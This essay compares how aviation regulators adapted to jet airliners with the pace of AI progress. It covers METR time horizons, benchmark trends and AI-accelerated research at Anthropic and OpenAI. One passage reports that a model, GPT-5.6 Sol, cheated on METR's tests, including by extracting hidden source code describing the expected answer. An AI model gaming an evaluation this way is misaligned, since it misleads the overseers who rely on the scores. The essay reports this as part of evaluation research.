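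International agreement did not help either. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) draws on aviation, nuclear power and finance to propose three layers of AI governance: industry standards, national regulation and international bodies. The Comet was subject to all three, but they all relied on the same mistaken belief about static tests.

### How Britain and the United States changed their rules

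The Air Registration Board announced its first change before the inquiry had reported. In November 1954 the government's lawyer told the court that the Board would require tank tests of complete pressure cabins, and at least two airframes of each new type, one to test for static strength and the other for fatigue. On 1 July 1956, 27 months after the grounding, a revision of the British requirements required the fatigue test to use a complete cabin not previously used for strength tests. De Havilland had been misled by fatigue results from a cabin that had already been through strength tests.

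The United States took a different approach. In February 1956 the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then wrote the country's aviation safety rules, adopted the Civil Aeronautics Board's *Miscellaneous Amendments Resulting from the 1955 Annual Airworthiness Review* (1956). Manufacturers could choose between two ways to show that a structure was safe from fatigue:

| | Fatigue strength | Fail-safe strength |
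|---|---|---|
| What the manufacturer had to show | The structure can withstand the repeated loads expected in service | The aircraft can survive the failure of any single main structural part |
| Evidence | Analysis, tests or both, with the service record of similar aircraft allowed | Analysis, tests or both, showing that the remaining structure can carry specified flight loads |
| Pressure cabins | Repeated pressure tests only "when circumstances require" | Normal cabin pressure added to the flight loads |

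Fail-safe design was only one of the options under the 1956 rule, although the rule is often remembered as requiring it. Boeing used fail-safe design for the 707, with alternative paths for the loads and features to stop cracks from spreading. The Comet's designers had instead relied on a safe life, a number of flights within which nothing important should break. Fail-safe design depends less on engineers correctly predicting where a crack will start, but it may make an aircraft heavier or more complex.

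In 1977 a Boeing 707 lost part of its tail to metal fatigue as it came in to land. The following year the United States began to require damage-tolerant design, in which inspectors must be able to find cracks before they become dangerous. In 1988 an 18-foot section of cabin tore off an older Boeing 737 in flight. The FAA's *Fatigue Evaluation of Structure* (1998) finally required evidence from full-scale fatigue tests, 42 years after Britain had done so for pressure cabins.

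#### Performance rules for turbine aircraft

In 1957, American performance rules on matters such as take-off and climb were almost twelve years old and had been written for piston-engined aircraft. The Civil Aeronautics Board's *Turbine-Powered Transport Category Airplanes of Current Design* (1957), a special regulation, replaced them for new turbine aircraft. It took effect on 27 August 1957, 14 months before Pan American's first 707 service.

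The main change concerned temperature. Hot air is thinner, so engines produce less thrust, wings produce less lift, and aircraft need more runway. The old rules set the required rate of climb for a standard temperature. The new rules required manufacturers to establish performance at every temperature in which the aircraft would operate, except for landing distances, for which the Board had not yet found a satisfactory method. The Board also lowered the minimum climb figures, because aircraft now had to meet them in hot weather too.

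Existing law normally required a manufacturer to meet only the rules in force when it applied for a certificate. Many applications for turbine aircraft were already pending, so most of the first generation would have been exempt from the latest requirements. The Board overrode this protection for every turbine airliner it had not yet certified.

The Board treated the regulation as provisional. It admitted that it had little operating experience, promised to consider changes "without delay", and planned to move the rules into the permanent code only after airlines had tried them. It issued a revised version in 1958, and the new Federal Aviation Agency, which had taken over writing safety rules, issued another in 1959.

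#### The Federal Aviation Agency

On 30 June 1956 a Super Constellation and a DC-7 collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard the two airliners. The pilots were flying under visual rules, which made them responsible for seeing and avoiding each other, and the airspace was not considered busy. American air traffic had more than doubled since the Second World War, but the government had done little to reduce the risk of collisions.

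Both aircraft in the accident had propellers, but jets made the underlying problem more urgent because two jets approaching head-on close at over 1,000 mph. According to FAA (2022), a congressional subcommittee was already holding hearings that covered the arrival of commercial jets and the mixing of military and civil traffic. Two more collisions followed in the spring of 1958, each between a civil and a military aircraft. President Eisenhower then asked Congress to act quickly (FAA, *Recognizing 67 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety*).

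Congress passed the Federal Aviation Act on 23 August 1958, just under 26 months after the Grand Canyon collision. The act created the Federal Aviation Agency, later renamed the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), to combine responsibility for air safety and air traffic control. FAA's *A Historical Perspective* attributes the act to both the approach of jet airliners and the series of collisions. FAA's *Thunder From the Canyon* describes the 1956 collision as triggering a reform that had been building since the end of the Second World War. On that account, Congress took more than a decade to deal with the traffic problem, and did so only after the collision had shown the public the danger.

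### What ICAO changed and what it left to states

ICAO, which people now propose as a model for AI, changed aircraft design less than one might expect. In the second half of the 1950s its members gave up on a detailed international design code. They kept broad standards in the annex on airworthiness and accepted that each certifying state would need a full code of its own. National authorities still decided whether a design was safe, inspected the factories and grounded aircraft. Britain could therefore require a fresh cabin for fatigue tests while the United States let manufacturers choose another method.

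Countries needed more common rules for runways, air traffic control and noise because their aircraft use each other's airports and airspace. ICAO had published the first edition of its aerodrome annex in 1951, a year before the Comet entered service. Jets then raised new problems on the ground. *Problems Arising in AGA Field*, an ICAO circular on turbine aircraft at aerodromes, covered pavement strength, engine heat and blast, spilled fuel, runway length and noise. Meeting the standards also required construction, and ICAO notes that compliance is still especially hard for airports built before the 1951 edition.

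Pressure altimeters become less accurate at the heights where jets fly, so in 1960 ICAO doubled the vertical distance between aircraft from 1,000 to 2,000 feet, generally above 29,000 feet. Controllers began returning to 1,000 feet only in 1997, over the North Atlantic, after better altimeters had made it safe.

According to ICAO, its Council replaced the whole text of its annex on aircraft operations in December 1966, eight years after the 707 entered service. The change, which a conference in Montreal had recommended a year earlier, was meant to bring the annex more into line with modern jets. The United States set noise limits for new jet designs in 1969, and ICAO adopted its own noise annex in April 1971, more than 12 years after the 707 entered service.

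These delays mattered less because ICAO was not the only safeguard. National authorities had already certified the jets and set operating limits, so airlines could fly them safely before 1966. People living near airports had no such protection from noise until the standards came in, and the older, louder jets kept flying for many years afterward.

### Why regulators could keep up

American regulators had more than four years between the first flight of Boeing's prototype and the first 707 service. They used that time to write the rules on fatigue and performance, and they could also learn from the British accidents. A regulator faced with the Comet in 1952 had no such experience. The governments that kept up with jets were therefore mostly those whose manufacturers came second.

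Only a handful of companies could build a large jet airliner, and each needed years and a great deal of money to do it. The Air Registration Board managed with a technical staff of about 125, partly because it let approved manufacturers inspect their own work under its supervision. The inquiry considered suggestions that inspectors should report directly to the Board, or that the Board should repeat the manufacturers' inspections, but found the existing system essentially satisfactory.

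Failures were also easy to notice. When a Comet broke up, the airline knew within hours which aircraft was missing and who was aboard, and investigators could compare the wreckage with other aircraft of the same type. But cracks in the cabin skin gave little warning, so regulators learned about fatigue only after people had died.

Grounding then gave them time. Every airliner had a registration, an owner and a certificate it needed to fly, and airlines had received few Comets. The government could therefore ground every Comet within days, including those already sold. The remedy was expensive for the manufacturer. Comets did not carry airline passengers again for more than four years, and by then Boeing was ready to compete.

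Regulators have used the same remedy several times since:

| Aircraft | What came before | Length of grounding |
|---|---|---|
| Comet, 1954 | Two unexplained break-ups, 56 deaths | More than four years, until a redesigned model entered service |
| Douglas DC-10, 1979 | An engine tore off at Chicago, 273 deaths | Five weeks |
| Boeing 787, 2013 | Two battery failures, no deaths | About three months |
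| Boeing 737 MAX, 2019 | Two crashes involving flight-control software, 346 deaths | 20 months in the United States |

Regulators acted on the 787 before anyone died. The 737 MAX case was more like the Comet's, because airlines kept flying the plane for more than four months after the first crash, until a second one in similar circumstances. The two crashes also reopened the question that the Comet inquiry had settled in favour of manufacturers. In 2020 Congress tightened the FAA's supervision of company employees who do certification work for the agency.

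### Slower progress and longer certification

Cruising speed stopped rising soon after the 707 arrived. Sound travels at about 660 mph at cruising altitude, and drag rises steeply as an aircraft approaches that speed. A Boeing 787 cruises at around 560 mph, almost the same as a 707. Concorde, which carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, flew at about 1,350 mph, but it burned a lot of fuel per passenger, and its sonic boom kept it from flying supersonically over most land. Airlines put only 14 into service. The highest airliner speeds, like the largest nuclear yields, were technically possible but not worthwhile for most users.

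Seats multiplied by speed kept growing for another decade. The Boeing 747 of 1970 had about 366 seats and cruised at around 565 mph, which gives about 207,000 seat-miles per hour. That was well above Concorde's 135,000, and it implies a doubling time of about 8 years from the 707. The Airbus A380 of 2007, with about 525 seats and a similar speed, raised the 747's figure by only 43% in nearly 38 years, a doubling time of more than 70 years. Manufacturers continued to improve fuel consumption, noise and safety, which this measure does not include.

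New designs also became less frequent. Boeing introduced the 707, 727, 737 and 747 within twelve years, but its next entirely new airliners entered service in 1982, 1983, 1995 and 2011. In between, Boeing introduced new versions of existing models, which can be harder to judge than they look. One was the 737 MAX, whose crashes involved software that Boeing had added to make it handle like earlier 737s.

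Certification has taken longer for some recent aircraft, though not all. American authorities certified the 707 nine months after the first production aircraft flew, but Boeing already had several years of experience with the prototype. The 787 took 20 months from its first flight in December 2009. The 777X, a larger version of an existing airliner, first flew in January 2020, and in October 2025 Boeing postponed the first delivery to 2027. Part of that delay came from closer scrutiny after the 737 MAX accidents, and part from problems with the engines and structure.

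## How fast AI capabilities are improving

Engineers could measure progress in bombs in kilotons and in airliners in miles per hour, but AI capability has no natural unit, so researchers have had to invent measures. The best known is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It is the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that METR predicts an AI agent will complete at a stated success rate. An agent is a model combined with software that lets it run code, use tools and work through many steps.

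METR estimated in November 2026 that the time horizon of leading models doubles about every 3.6 months. The largest nuclear yield took three times as long to double between 1945 and 1954. But unlike yield, which is a physical quantity, a time horizon is a statistical estimate that depends on which tasks METR chooses and how it scores them.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tests AI models on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task has clear instructions and a result that a computer can score.

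METR then pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one expert needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. For tasks without reliable timings, METR uses expert estimates or the times from its own quality checks.

Next, the agent tries every task six times, which makes about 1,000 runs. Reviewers look for runs in which it cheated. Analysts then fit a logistic curve, which in this case falls as tasks get longer:

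P(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

P is the chance of success, t is the time a human expert needs, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply P falls as t increases. The analysts choose the h and b that best match the agent's successes and failures. Suppose an agent has an h of two hours and a b of 1. The curve gives it an 80% chance of success on a 30-minute task, 50% on a two-hour task and 20% on an eight-hour task. Its 80% horizon is therefore 30 minutes.

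The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, though people often mistake it for the time an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish a task several times faster than a person would. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

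The human experts in the comparison start each task with no knowledge of the project, so they are more like new hires than experienced employees. METR also doesn't add short tasks together to make a long one, so it would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

### From seven months to 3.6

The yearly growth factor is 2 raised to the power of 12 ÷ the doubling time in months. A doubling time of 3.6 months means 3.33 doublings a year, which multiply the horizon by about ten.

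| METR's estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025, for models since 2019 | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| January 2026, for models since 2023 | 4.3 months | 6.9 times |
| November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10.1 times |

The latest figure comes from METR's updated chart, published in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, takes the figure from coverage in The Information and adds that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) mistakenly attributes a four-month doubling time to the original chart. METR reports seven months for the original data, and four months is close to the January 2026 estimate.

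The table makes the acceleration look steadier than it was, because METR changed both its tasks and the period it measured. METR's January update, *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), also estimated the trend using only models since 2024. The doubling time was 109 days on the old tasks and 89 days, or less than three months, on the new ones. November's doubling time of 3.6 months is no shorter, so it does not show that progress sped up during 2026.

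The evidence for a faster pace since 2024 grew stronger. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January update, METR's first report had suggested from only six models that time horizons might be doubling every three to five months. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

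Even forecasters who knew the trend well underestimated it. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, and gave a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. The best measured model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Seven weeks later, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) called that forecast much too conservative, because the next version had reached about 12 hours. GPT-6 Astra then reached roughly 40 hours, a working week, in September. The increase from five hours to 40 is three doublings in about ten months, or one every 3.3 months, which fits METR's trend.

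Nuclear yields grew this fast only in the eighteen months before the first hydrogen bomb test. AI time horizons have grown at close to this pace since 2024, across many models from several companies.

METR found that an exponential curve fitted its first data much better than a straight line or a faster-than-exponential curve. It does not fit a curve with a ceiling because it has seen no slowdown from which to estimate where the ceiling would be.

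*METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. Much of the recent gain comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from whether it succeeded. While this took up a small share of a company's computing budget, the company could expand it quickly by moving resources from elsewhere. Once it takes up a large share, it can grow only about as fast as the whole budget. The argument is reasonable, but METR's November figures show no break in the trend.

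### Faster and slower measures

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. When Tier 4 was released in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% (OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds this to 98%). Epoch revised the problems in between, so the two scores are not strictly comparable, but the revisions could not account for most of the difference.

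The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects, such as design or data work, and measures how often evaluators judge the result at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2.

| Test | Earlier score | Later score | Successes doubled every | Failures halved every |
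|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% | 97.6% | 3.3 months | 2.6 months |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% | 41.3% | 3 months | 17 months |

Success rates on the two tests rose at almost the same pace, but the failure rate fell more than six times as fast in mathematics. The failure rate matters to a client deciding whether to hire an agent instead of a freelancer, and the best agent still fails on most projects. Neither test's scores can keep improving at this rate for long, because they cannot exceed 100%. FrontierMath Tier 4 can no longer measure further progress.

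Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale, so that harder tests can still measure progress after models have mastered the easy ones. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, compared with 169 for GPT-6 Astra. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 166. The two Astra scores probably differ because Epoch re-estimates its scores as new results come in.

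The index has no meaningful zero, so a rise from 87 to 174 would not mean that a model had become twice as capable, and one cannot calculate a doubling time from the index. But if the index rises 14 points in the time that horizons grow tenfold, each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about four points. A straight line on Epoch's chart and an exponential on METR's can therefore describe the same progress, although they could give readers quite different impressions of its speed.

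A single score also hides differences between fields. Lee reports that Astra scored a record 170 on the mathematics part of the index but 164 on software engineering, below the 167 scored by Fable 5.1, an earlier Anthropic model.

*METR Time Horizons* notes that the index also began to rise faster in early 2024, which is some independent evidence of acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

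The computing power used to train frontier models has grown more slowly than time horizons. Epoch estimated in 2024 that it had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, doubling every five to six months. At that rate, a legal threshold set at the size of this year's largest training run would be a fifth to a quarter of the size of next year's largest.

Growth has been slower still when models have to answer immediately, with the horizon doubling only about once a year. Most current models first write out their reasoning, sometimes at great length, and this has produced much of the recent gain. The same kind of model can therefore appear to improve tenfold or twofold a year, depending on whether the test lets it write out its reasoning.

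### Running out of hard tasks

METR needs tasks that the best agents sometimes fail, and it has struggled to create them quickly enough. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that most tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less. The enlarged January set had 31 tasks longer than eight hours, and METR had timed humans on only five of them. Cotra recounts that by February, Claude Opus 4.6 could solve 14 of 19 long software engineering tasks at least some of the time, and four of them reliably.

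When an agent solves nearly all the test tasks, the upper end of its estimated time horizon becomes very uncertain. METR put the horizon of Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than 12 times the bottom, a difference of over three and a half doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the current pace. In May 2026 METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with the tasks it had.

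The November update added much longer tasks, but most of the human completion times for them are estimates, because timing people on long tasks is slow and expensive. To time three experts on each of 31 tasks that take 400 hours, ten times a 40-hour week, METR would have to pay for 37,200 hours of work, or about 18 years of one person's full-time employment. Each attempt would take ten weeks, during which the frontier horizon would grow by more than half. Evaluating an AI agent takes only a week or two.

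Cheating also makes the measurements harder to interpret. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR identified and counted runs that involved cheating.

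### How far the trend depends on METR's choices

Errors in the human times affect the doubling time less than they affect the horizons. If every task takes people twice as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon doubles, but the growth from one model to the next stays the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, added the uncertainty in human times to METR's analysis. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a consistent error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

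An error that grew with task length would be more serious. For instance, METR may have hired stronger experts for harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

A tenfold increase in the time a task takes people may also not always make it harder for a machine by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models with a more flexible curve. Between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for the models. Moving from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than moving from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

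Leading models passed through the easy range mainly in 2023 and 2024, so the growth of those years probably overstates how much they improved. The later growth, from hours to days, falls outside that range, so Fithian's result gives no reason to think that the recent doublings also overstate improvement.

*How to game the METR plot* makes the more sweeping criticism that the steady exponential trend is close to a tautology. Once analysts assume a logistic curve, a new model that solves one more task will almost automatically extend the trend. METR also tends to add models that it expects to advance the frontier, and developers deliberately train on similar tasks.

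This is a good warning about the smoothness of the line, especially because there are so few long tasks that one extra success can add hours to a model's horizon. But the logistic fit only converts a model's successes into a horizon. It contains no calendar dates, so it does not determine whether the next model arrives in three months or three years. Developers also aim for such tasks, which matters less for estimating how fast they can improve something they aim for than for estimating how fast everything else improves.

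### Work that needs judgment

Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as it can with code and much of mathematics. It is harder to apply when success is vaguely defined or takes months to confirm, as when choosing a research direction. Most of METR's tasks have been checkable by computer, so METR added some that were not.

In one task, agents designed new tests of AI models for METR to use, and METR staff scored the designs. According to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, staff considered none of them useful. Yet METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", when a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. Both can be true if staff thought the best designs were about good enough in principle but found none they would adopt, as Faisal's account suggests. Models had clearly improved within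 a year, but METR has too few such tasks to calculate a doubling time.

Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR had used a test of this kind in September, when it evaluated Opus 5.5 before its release (METR, 2026). The same evaluation included a competition to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget, and a computer can check the result.

The results are similar for ordinary office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. METR had expected a gap like this, and had already found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it.

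### Naam's comparison with company data

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam, an author and investor, argues that this gap is so large that the famous charts mislead people about both the level and the growth of AI capability. He compares forecasts with data that OpenAI and Google published about how agents perform on work from the companies' own staff. Much of that data comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, three days before Naam's article.

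At an 80% success rate, Naam's figures put the horizon in real work at about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Faisal quotes an adjusted 16 minutes for OpenAI. Naam then divides several benchmark-based estimates by these horizons:

| Estimate of the 80% horizon | Compared with OpenAI's data | Compared with Google's data |
|---|---|---|
| For the same models, converted from their Epoch index scores | 33 times as long | 41 times as long |
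| In the original AI 2027 scenario | 111 times | 114 times |
| For the frontier on 1 September 2026 (26.7 hours) | 133 times | 177 times |

AI 2027 is a widely read scenario from 2025 in which AI soon takes over AI research. The ratios of 33 and 41 are the fairest test of METR's method, because they compare the same models on benchmarks and in real work. The largest ratios seem to compare the best model anywhere with the models behind each company's data, so they partly reflect differences between models.

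Naam also argues that the gap between AI 2027 and real work is growing, and according to Faisal it has roughly tripled since June. A steady 3.6-month doubling cannot explain all of this, because it would have widened the gap by a factor of only about 2.2 from June to October, even if real work had not improved at all. Some of the tripling must come from the scenario's assumption that growth itself speeds up. Four months is also a short period for estimating a trend, particularly if employees gave the agents harder work as the agents improved.

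One of the three objections Naam's article answers is that the Epoch index may be a poor way to estimate METR horizons. Naam converts index scores into hours because METR has not measured every recent model. If four points equal one doubling, an estimate that is eight points too high makes the horizon four times too long. Correcting an error of that size would still leave a ratio of about eight, down from 33.

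Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies in the comparison. Naam has little Anthropic data and criticises the company for this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Fable 5.2 scored about twice as high as GPT-6 Astra on the Remote Labor Index, which is a real lead but offers little support for the idea that Anthropic's agents handle real tasks that are dozens of times longer.

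The third objection, that some real tasks are impossible, could matter much more. An employee may ask an agent for something that cannot work, or that requires access the agent does not have. The invented agent with a two-hour horizon has an 80% horizon of 30 minutes. If 15% of tasks at every length are impossible, it must succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and its 80% horizon falls to seven and a half minutes. If 20% are impossible, it has no 80% horizon. But more than 19% of tasks would have to be impossible to explain a ratio of 33.

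The 80% standard probably exaggerates the gap for a related reason. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports from OpenAI's data that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. Their 50% horizon in this work is therefore probably around two or three hours, at least ten times Naam's 80% figure, whereas the invented agent's two horizons differ by a factor of four. OpenAI's agents apparently fail at many short tasks but also succeed at many long ones.

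The kind of task explains some of this. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model. A single horizon, whether from METR's tests or a company's own records, describes such uneven performance badly. Naam is right that a working-week horizon doesn't mean an agent can dependably do a week of office work. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis found a fairly stable doubling time for tasks that a computer can check, and the company data covers too short a period to overturn that finding.

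## AI used to speed up AI research

AI companies develop new models by writing code, running experiments and checking results, and their existing models can now do some of this work. The more of it a model does, the sooner the next model may arrive, and that model can do even more. People in the field call this feedback loop recursive self-improvement, although some use the term only for a later stage when models need little human help. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the loop in September 2026 as the main driver of AI advances and urged the industry to slow down.

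The doubling times in the previous section will keep getting shorter if the feedback loop between AI and AI research is strong, but if it is weak, AI may do a growing share of the research without speeding up progress at all.

### When a loop speeds up

Suppose a company takes 12 months to develop its first model, and each new model makes its researchers 1.5 times as fast as before. The time to the next model then depends on how much harder it is to build than the last one:

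| Work each model requires, compared with the last | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 12 months | 8 months | 5.3 months | 3.6 months |
| 1.5 times as much | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Twice as much | 12 months | 16 months | 21.3 months | 28.4 months |

In the first row, the intervals shrink so fast that any number of models would fit into 36 months, though in practice the company would first run short of something such as chips or electricity. In the second row, AI helps more with every model, but models arrive only as often as before. Evidence that AI does a growing share of the research is therefore not enough to show that progress is accelerating.

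### Eight times the code

AI speeds up some parts of research much more than others. A project might need five weeks of programming and five weeks of reading, planning and discussion. If AI makes the programming eight times as fast, the whole project takes 5.6 weeks, which is only 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the project would still take five weeks.

Engineers call this Amdahl's law, and Anthropic has run into it. As its model Claude wrote more code, human review became the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

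Anthropic reports that in the second quarter of 2026, its engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. The company's *When AI builds itself* warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

Kwa (2026) calculates that if research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, as in the ten-week project, researchers could have used at most twice as much code. They produced eight times as much, which might mean either that much of the new code is worth little or that extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work. Kwa is a researcher at METR, where not all colleagues agree with the analysis.

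For the second possibility, Kwa used a standard formula from economics, the Cobb-Douglas function, and assumed that researchers used to spend half their time on code:

researcher speed-up = 8^0.5 = 2.83

Researchers also need computing power for experiments. Kwa therefore applied an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, in which the overall speed of research rises with researcher speed to the power of 0.55:

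overall speed-up = 2.83^0.55 = 1.77

Eight times as much code therefore produces less than twice the progress, even if every line is as useful as before. AI also tends to write longer code for the same job. Kwa roughly adjusts for this and estimates that researchers become about twice as fast, while overall progress speeds up by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.5. However, the calculation leaves out any help AI gives with work other than coding.

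### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR tried to measure the acceleration more directly. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, it placed the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. Its access was unusually broad, but Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that it did not include unrestricted use of internal systems or unreleased models.

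METR's headline estimate, a doubling of Anthropic's pace since October 2025, applies to well-specified tasks. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
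| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR says the figure in the last row may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, while other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. On a simple reading, that would mean AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. As Mowshowitz points out, METR's staff had not expected much acceleration, so they were probably not just finding what they were looking for.

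dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that it also fits a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before the jump. dprkay accepts that a jump alone does not fit the data, but adds that two of the 11 researchers quoted by METR mentioned hiring as a cause, and one of those two considered it the biggest cause.

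Outsiders cannot settle this, because Anthropic redacted evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose the existence of redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it concedes that the public has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

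The access still revealed figures that the public could not have learned otherwise. In its public report in August, Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

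Anthropic's safety policy also has a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. The company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). A threshold of exactly two is hard to enforce because METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

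Cotra, who did not work on the assessment, also estimated how much faster researchers would have to work to double the overall pace of progress. Progress comes from larger training runs as well as better algorithms, so companies would have to improve algorithms two to three times as fast. Those improvements require both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and experiments do not speed up, labour would have to speed up by the square of the increase in algorithmic progress, or four to nine times.

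Cotra guesses that the actual figure is about ten, because researchers find the easiest improvements first. Anthropic staff informally report about 12. Both are much higher than the 2.83 that Kwa derived in July from code alone. AI models improved between July and November and help with more than code, but the size of the gap also shows how much the estimate depends on the economic model.

### Company figures on AI-led work

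In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models did the rating, so the estimate could be too high if they overrate the work of similar models or give routine tasks as much weight as important decisions.

A rise from 1% to 26% in six months is a doubling about every five and a half weeks. That pace cannot continue, because the share would pass 100% within three months. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year.

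If people lead 74% of the company's work at their old pace and Claude adds the other 26%, the company does 1.35 times as much as people would alone. For the company to double its pace, Claude would also have to speed up the work that people lead.

OpenAI says its agents do three days of work for every day its researchers do (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*). By that count, agents do three-quarters of the work, compared with about a quarter at Anthropic. The two companies almost certainly differ more in what they count than in how much they use AI, because an agent can do days of work on a project that a person leads.

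OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than the amount of code and the number of experiments, because research has many possible bottlenecks and people still set priorities and decide which results to pursue.

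OpenAI's November data supports this caution, because its agents still failed at most complex coding tasks for inference. By Amdahl's law, the tasks that AI cannot speed up limit the overall speedup. Cost may become another limit. According to dprkay, OpenAI's charts show that a researcher at the 90th percentile of AI use was using about $7,500 of AI a day at list price by mid-August, twice as much as five weeks earlier. OpenAI's actual costs are probably much lower, but spending cannot double every five weeks for long.

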